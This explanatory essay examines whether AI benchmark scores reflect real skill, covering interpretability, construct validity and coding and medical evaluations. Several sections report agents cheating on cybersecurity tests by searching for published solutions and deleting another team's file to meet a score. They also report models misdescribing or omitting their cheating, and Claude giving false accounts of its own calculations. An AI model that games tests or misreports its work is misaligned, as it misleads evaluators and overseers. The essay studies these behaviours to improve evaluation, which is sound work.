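An agent that can take actions may be able to obtain the answer without solving the problem. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. In each puzzle, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a practice system. An AI judge, an automatic check and human reviewers examined the record of each attempt for signs that the agent had cheated, for example by looking for a published solution.

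The models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. All but one of the models cheated on at least one puzzle. Cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score by the largest proportion. It passed ten puzzles, only two of them without cheating.

The models in these runs had a web search tool, and nobody had told them not to look for solutions. The results are therefore better evidence about what the scores mean than about whether the models would break a rule. An agent that finds the answer online passes whether or not it could have solved the puzzle, so its pass is almost no evidence that it has the skill.

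An agent that cheats on a puzzle may still be able to solve it honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 first passed 19 puzzles, 8 of them honestly. When the researchers gave it the same puzzles again and told it not to cheat, it passed 20, all honestly. They ran each model only once under each set of instructions, but they estimate that two runs could differ by about four puzzles by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase from 8 to 20 honest passes.

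Across all the models, the average share of honest passes rose from 26.1% to 36.0%. Forbidding shortcuts had brought little improvement on the hardest science questions, which suggests that the models lacked the skill to answer them. In the cybersecurity puzzles, the models had often cheated when they did not need to, so an auditor who just subtracted the cheated passes would have underestimated the skill of several models.

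The label also covers some passes that may have been partly honest, because the researchers counted a pass as cheated if the record contained any sign of cheating, even if the attempt failed and the agent then solved the puzzle itself. The 26.1% is therefore closer to a minimum than to a measure of what the models could do.

These distinctions matter because people use such scores to judge how dangerous a model is. Kouremetis and colleagues note that Anthropic had reported a pass rate of almost 100% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark saturated. In the researchers' own first round, that model passed 20 of the 23 puzzles, 15 of them without cheating. They found no sign that any of the four developers that assess their models' cybersecurity abilities had checked those results for cheating.

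### How often agents cheat

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that AI models had cheated in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as acting outside a task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by an unintended route. Every model AISI had tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives rates for five models, with 475 runs each, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

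These rates count attempts to cheat, so they don't measure how much cheating would have raised the scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and believes no successful cheating has affected those results. It treats the rates as minimums because its automatic monitor can miss cases.

How often a model tries to cheat depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of AISI's runs but on 56.5% of the Cybench puzzles when it had no instruction against cheating. With the strictest instruction, the Cybench figure fell to 8.7%. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. AISI suggests that much depends on how developers train a particular model.

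The security company Gray Swan measures cheating on more ordinary tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covered 20 models and 25 scenarios in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Gray Swan reports a rate of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, so two models from the same developer can differ greatly.

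In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using. A scoring rule that measured only free space would have counted this as a success. A low rate of cheating makes a model's passes easier to trust, but it does not show how many of the tasks the model can do, because a model can also fail without cheating.

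Auditors can avoid some of the difficulty of judging records by using tasks that have no legitimate solution, because any pass must then break the rules. Kouremetis and colleagues describe a coding benchmark, ImpossibleBench, that uses such tasks. AISI once gave a model an impossible task by accident, after setting up a test incorrectly. The model tried so persistently to get round the problem that it set off a security alert. An impossible task can measure how readily a model cheats, but it can't show whether the model has the skill.

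Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking its actions. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. The models also often left the cheating out of the reasoning they wrote while working. AISI could detect these omissions because it had a separate record of what the models had done. A grader reading a physics derivation usually has only the steps the model wrote down.

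## Inspection of the model's internal workings

A model's written steps may not reflect how it reached its answer, so an evaluator may want to examine the calculation itself. Anyone with full access to a neural network can record every number it computes while producing an answer. Working out what the numbers mean is hard, because there are so many and none are labeled.

Researchers use three main techniques. An influence map shows which parts of the input contributed most to an answer. A probe tests whether the network's internal activity contains a particular piece of information, such as the distance between two planets. In an intervention, researchers change that activity and record what happens to the answer. Interventions give the strongest evidence about which rule a network uses, because they test cause and effect. Maps give the weakest evidence, but they can reveal a fault that nobody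 suspected.

### The photographer's tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of system that summarises small patches of a picture. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The two systems were almost equally good at picking out photographs of horses. The network scored 81.60 and the older classifier 80.45 on average precision, which measures how well a system ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one.

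To make an influence map, the researchers started with the number representing a system's support for the answer "horse". They divided it among the units in the previous layer, roughly in proportion to what each had contributed, and repeated this layer by layer until every pixel had a share. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's maps often highlighted the bottom left corner, where some pictures had a tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the pattern for almost a decade.

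The researchers then edited some pictures to check what the maps suggested. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The maps showed which part of the picture to edit, though any tester could have made the edits themselves.

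The tag cannot explain the classifier's whole score, since most horse pictures had no tag. The researchers used software to group similar maps together, and found that the classifier also used horses with riders, as well as hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. The same method exposed a fault in the neural network that people had missed when they examined the maps by hand. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make the pictures square, which was usually plain blue because the pictures showed sky.

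A map shows which parts of an input a system relied on, but not how it used them. If a map highlights a horse, the system might be using the animal's outline or the texture of its coat. Different kinds of map can also highlight different things. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that had learned to play Breakout, a game in which the player knocks down a wall with a ball. Their maps highlighted the tunnel that the network dug through the wall. A popular alternative, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output, did not highlight the tunnel at all.

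### A fault that other systems inherit

Developers often train one large model without labels and then build many smaller systems on top of it. The large model learns to turn each picture into a list of numbers, with similar lists for related pictures. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues found in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) that such models can also rely on irrelevant cues, and that every system built on them can inherit the fault.

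Researchers trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 from the lists of numbers produced by PubMedCLIP, a model that had learned from medical images and their captions. The classifier's average accuracy was 88.6%, with equal weight given to X-rays with and without the disease. Of the 70 test X-rays without COVID-19, 45 came from the National Institutes of Health, and the classifier got all of these right. The other 25 came from a more varied collection, and the classifier wrongly identified 40% of them as COVID-19. The researchers also mapped which parts of two X-rays made PubMedCLIP treat them as similar. In pairs of COVID-19 cases, the maps highlighted written annotations that appeared on both X-rays.

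CLIP, a general image model trained in a similar way, also relied on text. A classifier built on it named the type of truck correctly in 85.0% of pictures, but in only 80.5% after the researchers added a logo to every picture. They then removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text, and the classifier scored 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% on those with logos. The text features had therefore caused most of the drop, and the model could recognise trucks just as well without them.

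### Information that is present but unused

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. It is usually a weighted sum of the recorded numbers. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activity contains the information in a simple form. The network may still not use that information to produce its answer.

A probe can also miss information that the network stores in an unexpected form. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites research on networks that had learned the board game Othello. Probes for the position of the pieces gave different results depending on whether the target was the ordinary board or a version with the colours swapped according to whose turn it was.

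Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, combined a probe with an intervention to study three language models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They wrote physics problems, each with an irrelevant detail, and used algebra software to confirm that the detail could not affect the answer. One problem was to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and it included the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres, but the probability it gave to that answer was 64% lower for the largest floor than for the smallest.

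The researchers called a problem "sensitive" if changing the detail could reduce the probability of the right answer by at least 39%. Of 140 problems, 70 were sensitive for Qwen and 32 for Llama-3.1-8B. An ordinary score would not show this sensitivity whenever the model still answers correctly.

Before Qwen started to answer, a probe of its activity could partly predict which problems were sensitive. Given one sensitive problem and one that was not, the probe rated the sensitive one higher 76.0% of the time. A simple predictor based on how uncertain the model was about its next word did so 72.7% of the time, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The result therefore gives little reason to think the probe detected anything more specific than uncertainty.

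Mishra and colleagues learned more by disabling four of Qwen's attention heads, which are components that move information from one part of a text to another. On 20 problems that were strongly sensitive to the irrelevant detail, this eliminated the loss of confidence, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Accuracy on 40 other problems stayed at about 70%, so the intervention had not simply damaged the model. These heads evidently contributed to the irrelevant detail's effect on the answer.

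The explanation is still incomplete. On average, disabling the heads made Qwen more confident when the irrelevant number changed, so it did not restore a method that ignores the number. Adding the pattern that the probe had found, even at high strength, made only 37% of the problems that were not sensitive become sensitive. The same kind of intervention had no reliable effect in Llama or in the largest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, so an evaluator cannot assume that a mechanism found in one model exists in another.

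### Addition on a circle

When a network is very small, researchers can sometimes work out almost all of the method it uses. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

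The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is known as "grokking". Training accuracy was perfect before and after the improvement, so it could not show whether the network had memorised the answers or learned to add.

The researchers found that the trained network places numbers around a circle. It represents a number *a* by the sine and cosine of an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. Adding 113 to *a* turns the point through *k* full circles and brings it back to the same place, which is exactly what this kind of addition needs. The network then combines the two angles using an identity from school trigonometry:

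cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A similar identity gives the sine. The network uses both to score each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

With only one value of *k*, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. If *k* is 14, for example, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores only about 1.4.

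Nanda and colleagues inferred this method from patterns in the network's numbers, then confirmed it by intervening on the network. Performance fell to chance when they removed the components for the five values of *k*, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. So the network needed the components for those five values and could do the task with them alone.

The researchers then removed the same five components at different points in training, and measured performance on the training pairs, to see when the network had learned the method. For the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorising and did not use the components. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them did more and more harm, although the network's ordinary training and test results barely changed. The network was gradually building the circular method during this period, but its test score stayed poor because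 its memorised answers still interfered on new pairs. Test performance improved suddenly only after that, as the network lost the memorised answers.

Training penalised large weights, and the circular method needs less weight than memorising every answer. The networks did not grok without this penalty or something similar. Simplicity bias, which often leads networks to shortcuts, seems to have favoured the intended skill here.

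In this case, the final test score alone would have shown that the network could add, since the researchers could test every remaining pair. Knowing the network's method would be more valuable for skills that nobody can test exhaustively, but the method is also much harder to find for those skills. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyze one small network, and their measures apply only to this kind of task.

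They also had to recognise the algorithm. Someone who looked only for the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying would have found no sign of it, and might have wrongly concluded that the network had memorised everything. Different networks can also solve the problem in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier research in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different methods for this sum.

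### How a language model adds

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. When the model adds 36 and 59, one part estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 90 and 99, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. But when someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

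Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from human-written texts but had to develop its own way of adding. The mismatch is no evidence that the model cannot add, because combining a good estimate with an exact last digit is a sound method. The model's explanation is still false, and a grader who relied on it would credit the model with the wrong method. The rules that models gave for the ConceptARC puzzles may also differ from the ones they used.

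Other explanations the model gave were more misleading. When the researchers asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to produce steps that led to it.

Finding no trace of a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand what it shows for a prompt of a few dozen words. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains that the researchers trace the steps in a "replacement model", which swaps some of the original parts for ones that are easier to interpret. Some of what they see may therefore come from the replacement rather than the original model.

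Researchers can test whether a step in such a trace affects the answer by altering that step. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model appeared to identify Texas first and then its capital, Austin. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model combined two facts rather than just recalling a memorised answer to the whole question.

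In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a way to find misleading explanations with fewer resources. They measured how firmly a model had settled on its final answer after each step of its written reasoning. In one experiment, they told the model that a Stanford professor believed the answer was a certain number. They counted a solution as a shortcut if the model got the answer right with this hint and wrong without it. Models tended to settle on an answer early when they used the hint, and more gradually when they did not need it.

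On mathematics problems, this measure ranked a shortcut as more suspicious than an honest solution 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On questions about computer code, it did so only 64% of the time. Early confidence is also ambiguous, because the model may simply find the question easy. Zhang and colleagues made this less likely by using difficult mathematics problems. They tested only models with 3 billion or 4 billion parameters.

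### Orbits without Newton's law

A network can also make excellent predictions by a method that does not transfer to a related task. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

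The researchers then gave the model some examples of the gravitational forces on planets and trained it to predict others. Under Newton's law, the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

The model predicted forces poorly, although it should have learned them easily if it already used masses, positions and velocities to predict orbits. When the researchers searched for formulas that fitted its predictions in five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the examples contained enough information.

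The researchers trained the model further and looked only at its new predictions, so their method tests transfer and does not inspect the model's internals. They preferred it because a probe can find several quantities in a model but cannot show which of them the model uses. But a failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because the network might contain useful information that the further training did not draw on.

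The original score accurately reflected how well the system predicted orbits. Kepler described planetary orbits accurately as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a law of gravity. A system can likewise predict orbits very well by extending ellipses, so accurate predictions do not show that it can calculate forces.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the others. The instructions did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although these models had almost certainly encountered Newton's law in their training text. They may have known the law but failed to recognise that it applied.

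*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) used probes to investigate why the orbit model had failed. The model had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate codes, and nothing indicated which codes stood for neighbouring positions. A probe could recover the coordinates from the model's representation of these codes with an R² of only 0.86, and circular orbits came out as blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, the model could hardly have worked out distances or forces.

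The researchers then trained new networks that received exact coordinates and varied how many past positions each network could use. They probed the networks for the force on the planet and the shape of its elliptical orbit.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks that could use more positions made better predictions, so a developer who chose a network by its score would have picked one that represented ellipses more accurately than forces. Someone who saw only a single probe with an R² of 0.9 for the force could easily mistake it for a success, but another network in the table reached 0.999.

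These probes do not prove that the networks used the information they represented, but it is hard to see how the network given two positions could have made its predictions without it. Over a short interval, a planet's next position is roughly twice its current position minus its previous one, plus a correction that depends on the force. To predict the next position accurately from only two positions, a network has to compute something equivalent to that correction.

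Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe requires researchers to know in advance what to look for. They could look for ellipses and forces because Kepler and Newton had already described them. If a network discovered a law new to physics, nobody would know to train a probe for it.

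## Comparisons across benchmarks and with results in use

Most people who rely on a model's score cannot inspect the model. They can still compare the score with the model's scores on other tests, and with how well it does the work that the test is supposed to represent. Psychologists have made such comparisons for decades, because they can't observe a person's abilities directly either. They use them to establish a test's construct validity, which is the extent to which it measures the intended ability, or "construct", such as reasoning.

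### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose an accounting firm chooses a language model to prepare tax returns because it has the highest score on a reasoning benchmark. The firm could ask for four kinds of evidence that the score reflects the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

Content validity requires the questions to represent the whole skill. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because AIME bans calculators, its questions keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score would not show that a model can handle the awkward numbers on a tax return.

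Convergent validity requires a score to agree with scores on other tests of the same or a closely related skill. GSM8K and MathQA both consist of math word problems, so a model that does well on one should do well on the other. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that the two benchmarks often ranked models differently, so at least one must measure something besides skill at word problems.

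Discriminant validity requires that a test's scores not depend on abilities the test isn't meant to measure. Bean and colleagues report that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed asked for answers in a structured format such as JSON. If scores on a reasoning test correlated as strongly with formatting ability as with scores on other reasoning tests, the test would not isolate reasoning.

A score has criterion validity if it predicts an outcome that matters outside the test. For the firm, that outcome might be the share of tax returns a model completes without a mistake. The firm needs this evidence most, because a benchmark could pass the other checks and still predict poorly how well a model completes tax returns.

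### A network or an argument

An evaluator needs a theory to predict which scores should agree. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observable things. They called these relations a nomological network. For example, reasoning might help people continue number sequences and solve logic puzzles, correlate with working memory, and have little to do with emotional intelligence. A reasoning test is valid if its scores fit that pattern.

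Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane defined validity in terms of how a score is used. On their argument-based account, validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, and that person must set out the evidence and assumptions behind it. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person concludes that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another concludes that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Both conclusions rest on the same score, but the second needs much more support.

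Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, urges researchers to use the network account for language models. He thinks the argument-based account leaves too unclear what "reasoning" means in a machine, which is what people disagree about. He also rejects a third account, by Denny Borsboom, which requires the ability to exist inside the test-taker and cause the scores. He considers that too demanding because research on the insides of language models has mostly explained narrow behaviour such as addition. The network account is also practical for machines, because running one model on dozens of tests is much easier than persuading people to take them.

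Freiesleben proposes that researchers draw the network before writing any questions. They would then build a test for each narrow task and check whether the scores of many models correlate as the network predicts. He suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported map of human mental abilities, but accepts that models may need a different one. If the scores don't fit, either the tests or the network could be wrong, and he would usually suspect the tests first.

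Freiesleben's case is convincing for researchers who want to know what a benchmark measures. The argument-based account better fits the accounting firm's narrower problem. The firm needs a reason to believe that this score predicts correct tax returns, and it can do without a theory of machine reasoning. Freiesleben allows for this, and says that the network account should include parts of the argument-based one for questions about the legal or ethical consequences of scores.

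### How often designers check

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks that had appeared at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, even counting those whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' aims better. Some compared the benchmark with others that measured something similar (35.2%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%).

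Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, a reader could not easily tell whether a one-point lead reflected a better model or chance.

A benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. For example, a test that asks a model to write a working database query needs little argument to show that it measures that skill. But fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks like this one. The percentages are also approximate, because the reviewers had to use judgement. When two of them coded the same article, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

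### One factor or several

Factor analysis is the usual way to compare many tests at once. It looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations between scores. In the simplest version, each model *i* has one general level *g*, and its score on test *j* is

score*ᵢⱼ* = *λⱼgᵢ* + remainder

The loading *λⱼ* measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. If all the quantities are standardized and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, two tests with loadings of 0.9 would have a correlation of 0.81.

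*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied this to a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. The leaderboard had twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, meaning models at particular reasoning settings. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", which means they imitate paid professional work or tasks that take many steps with software tools. Zhu asked whether these four measured anything that the eight more academic ones did not. The main results rest on only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

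Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first still accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and a standard rule for choosing the number of factors gave only one. The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of those eleven scores accounted for 77.1% of the variation in the economic scores, and three factors accounted for 80.8%. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it barely changed when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. However, using several factors improved predictions only with linear methods, which were the most accurate. Methods based on decision trees did better with the single average.

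One number captures most, but probably not quite all, of the differences between these models. The result doesn't show that the economic benchmarks measure a distinct skill, because several factors also predicted the academic benchmarks better than one did. And when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors.

Other studies have found different numbers of factors. Zhu cites one that found three among 29 models and another that found eight among 60. The number depends partly on the rule researchers use to decide which factors to keep, so it is not a reliable count of models' skills.

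### Why scores rise together

General ability is one explanation for a dominant factor. A model that follows instructions and reasons well should do better on nearly any test, and people's scores on different mental tests also correlate positively. But benchmark scores could also correlate because something other than general ability raises them all, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age.

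Newer models usually beat older ones on most tests. Release date accounted for about half the variation in Zhu's dominant factor (*R*² = 0.505), which means a correlation of about 0.71. If two tests each had that correlation with release date and nothing else in common, they would correlate at about 0.5 (0.71 × 0.71). Release date could therefore account for much of the average correlation of 0.79, but not all.

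Tests of unrelated skills would still correlate if both skills improved every year, so adjusting for release date matters when judging whether two tests measure the same skill. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the dominant factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of the drop is very uncertain, and the data are also compatible with no drop. Newer models may score higher because they are more capable, and Zhu says that the adjustment removes some real progress.

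*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found the same pattern with model size on an older leaderboard. The dominant factor was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Zhu reports that it accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns proposed a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, allowing for some measurement error. It predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method that left out measurement error. Zhu could not make the same adjustment for size because developers mostly keep the sizes of leading models secret.

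Training for tests is a third explanation. A developer can train a model on many kinds of exam question, which might raise all its scores without improving its performance elsewhere as much, much as preparing pupils for one test inflated their scores. If only some developers prepare their models for GSM8K, however, its ranking will agree less with those of related tests. *Test-time RL alignment* gave all the models the same kind of preparation before each test, and the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA then agreed much better, so some of the original disagreement had come from unequal preparation.

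Correlations between benchmarks can't show which explanation is right, because scores would rise together under all three. Telling the explanations apart requires comparing benchmark scores with something outside the benchmarks.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming allows a good comparison between benchmark scores and results in use, because software projects already have a way to judge whether work is good enough. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a project maintainer decides whether to merge it into the official code. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading benchmark for coding models, uses real problems from such projects but judges solutions with automatic tests instead of a maintainer's review.

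In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large software projects. The model's code passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to merge.

Only 4 of the 15 submissions had passed the automatic tests, so that result reflects less badly on the tests than it seems to. One of those four had a fault in its main function, which the tests should have caught. All four included too few tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, compared with the 1.3 hours the original programmers had needed for an average task.

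In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 submissions by five models and 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model whose work they accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

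After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their submissions than when automatic tests did. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the submissions that passed the tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

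The maintainers' reasons for rejecting the code matter more than the size of the gap. Sometimes the code did not solve the problem or broke something else. The model had then failed at the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, and the automatic tests did not detect the failure. In other cases the code worked but was too long or ignored the project's conventions. The benchmark did not test for these faults, so a high score was no evidence either way about whether the model could avoid them.

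A rejection for poor style doesn't show that a model can't write in the right style. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim to have found a basic limit on the models' abilities, and thinks better instructions would solve many of the problems. An evaluator could test this by giving a model the project's conventions and the maintainer's comments and letting it try again. If the model still failed, it would probably lack the skill.

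### Merged code and finished work

Maintainers make mistakes too, so their decisions are an imperfect standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that maintainers had merged and that AI agents had written to make software run faster. Nine brought no significant improvement or made things worse. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. For example, if 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The same agent usually supplied the fix.

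A company may care more about how much its programmers get done than about any single change. In early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 20% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, although leading models could already solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR then started a second experiment with newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They may well have been the ones AI helped most, in which case the results would understate how useful it is.

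In June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and programmers who had been using it went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard studied the effect on their work. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) reports that the rate at which their changes were merged hardly fell, even though Fable 5 had higher benchmark scores than the older models.

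This is weak evidence that the two models were equally useful. Programmers with a weaker model might choose easier tasks or spend longer on each one, and the merge rate would not show it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided this problem by giving everyone the same task, making a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a small pilot on one task, and Opus 4.6 is older than the model in Hua's study. Still, it suggests that a better model can save a lot of time on a hard problem without affecting the merge rate for routine changes.

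### Medical advice

A model can also have the knowledge that a test measures and still fail to help people. Researchers at Oxford showed this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*). Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors and had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

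The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either question. Part of the explanation is in the conversations, where participants often left out important details about the symptoms and did not always take up the right suggestion when the model made it.

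The models clearly had the medical knowledge to name the conditions. The trial tested a different skill: getting the necessary facts from someone who doesn't know which facts matter, then giving an answer that the person will act on. An exam with all the symptoms written out doesn't test this. The participants also contributed to the poor results, so the figures measure how people and models performed together. However, the models identified the right level of care only 56.3% of the time even when given the full scenario, so the conversations with participants explain only part of the failure on that question.

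The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But developers can't find out whether they do from a medical exam, or even from a simulated patient. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, the results did not predict how real people would do.

### Rankings without levels

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that people look for the wrong thing in benchmarks, which mainly produce rankings of models. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks. Scores change even between similar datasets, but the order of the models is much more stable. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, for example, every score fell but the order changed much less. Hardt develops this argument in a book, which Quanta Magazine introduces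 in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

His strongest example is ImageNet's counterpart ImageNot, a collection of noisy web pictures that researchers made the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. If those designs had succeeded only by exploiting quirks of ImageNet, the order should have changed. This explains how ImageNet, despite its flaws, could guide a decade of real progress.

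However, the experiment supports a claim about network designs, not about what any trained network has learned. A design that is good at finding patterns will find useful ones in both ImageNot and ImageNet, but they may be shortcuts in both datasets. The best design could therefore be the one that is best at learning shortcuts, such as detecting grass.

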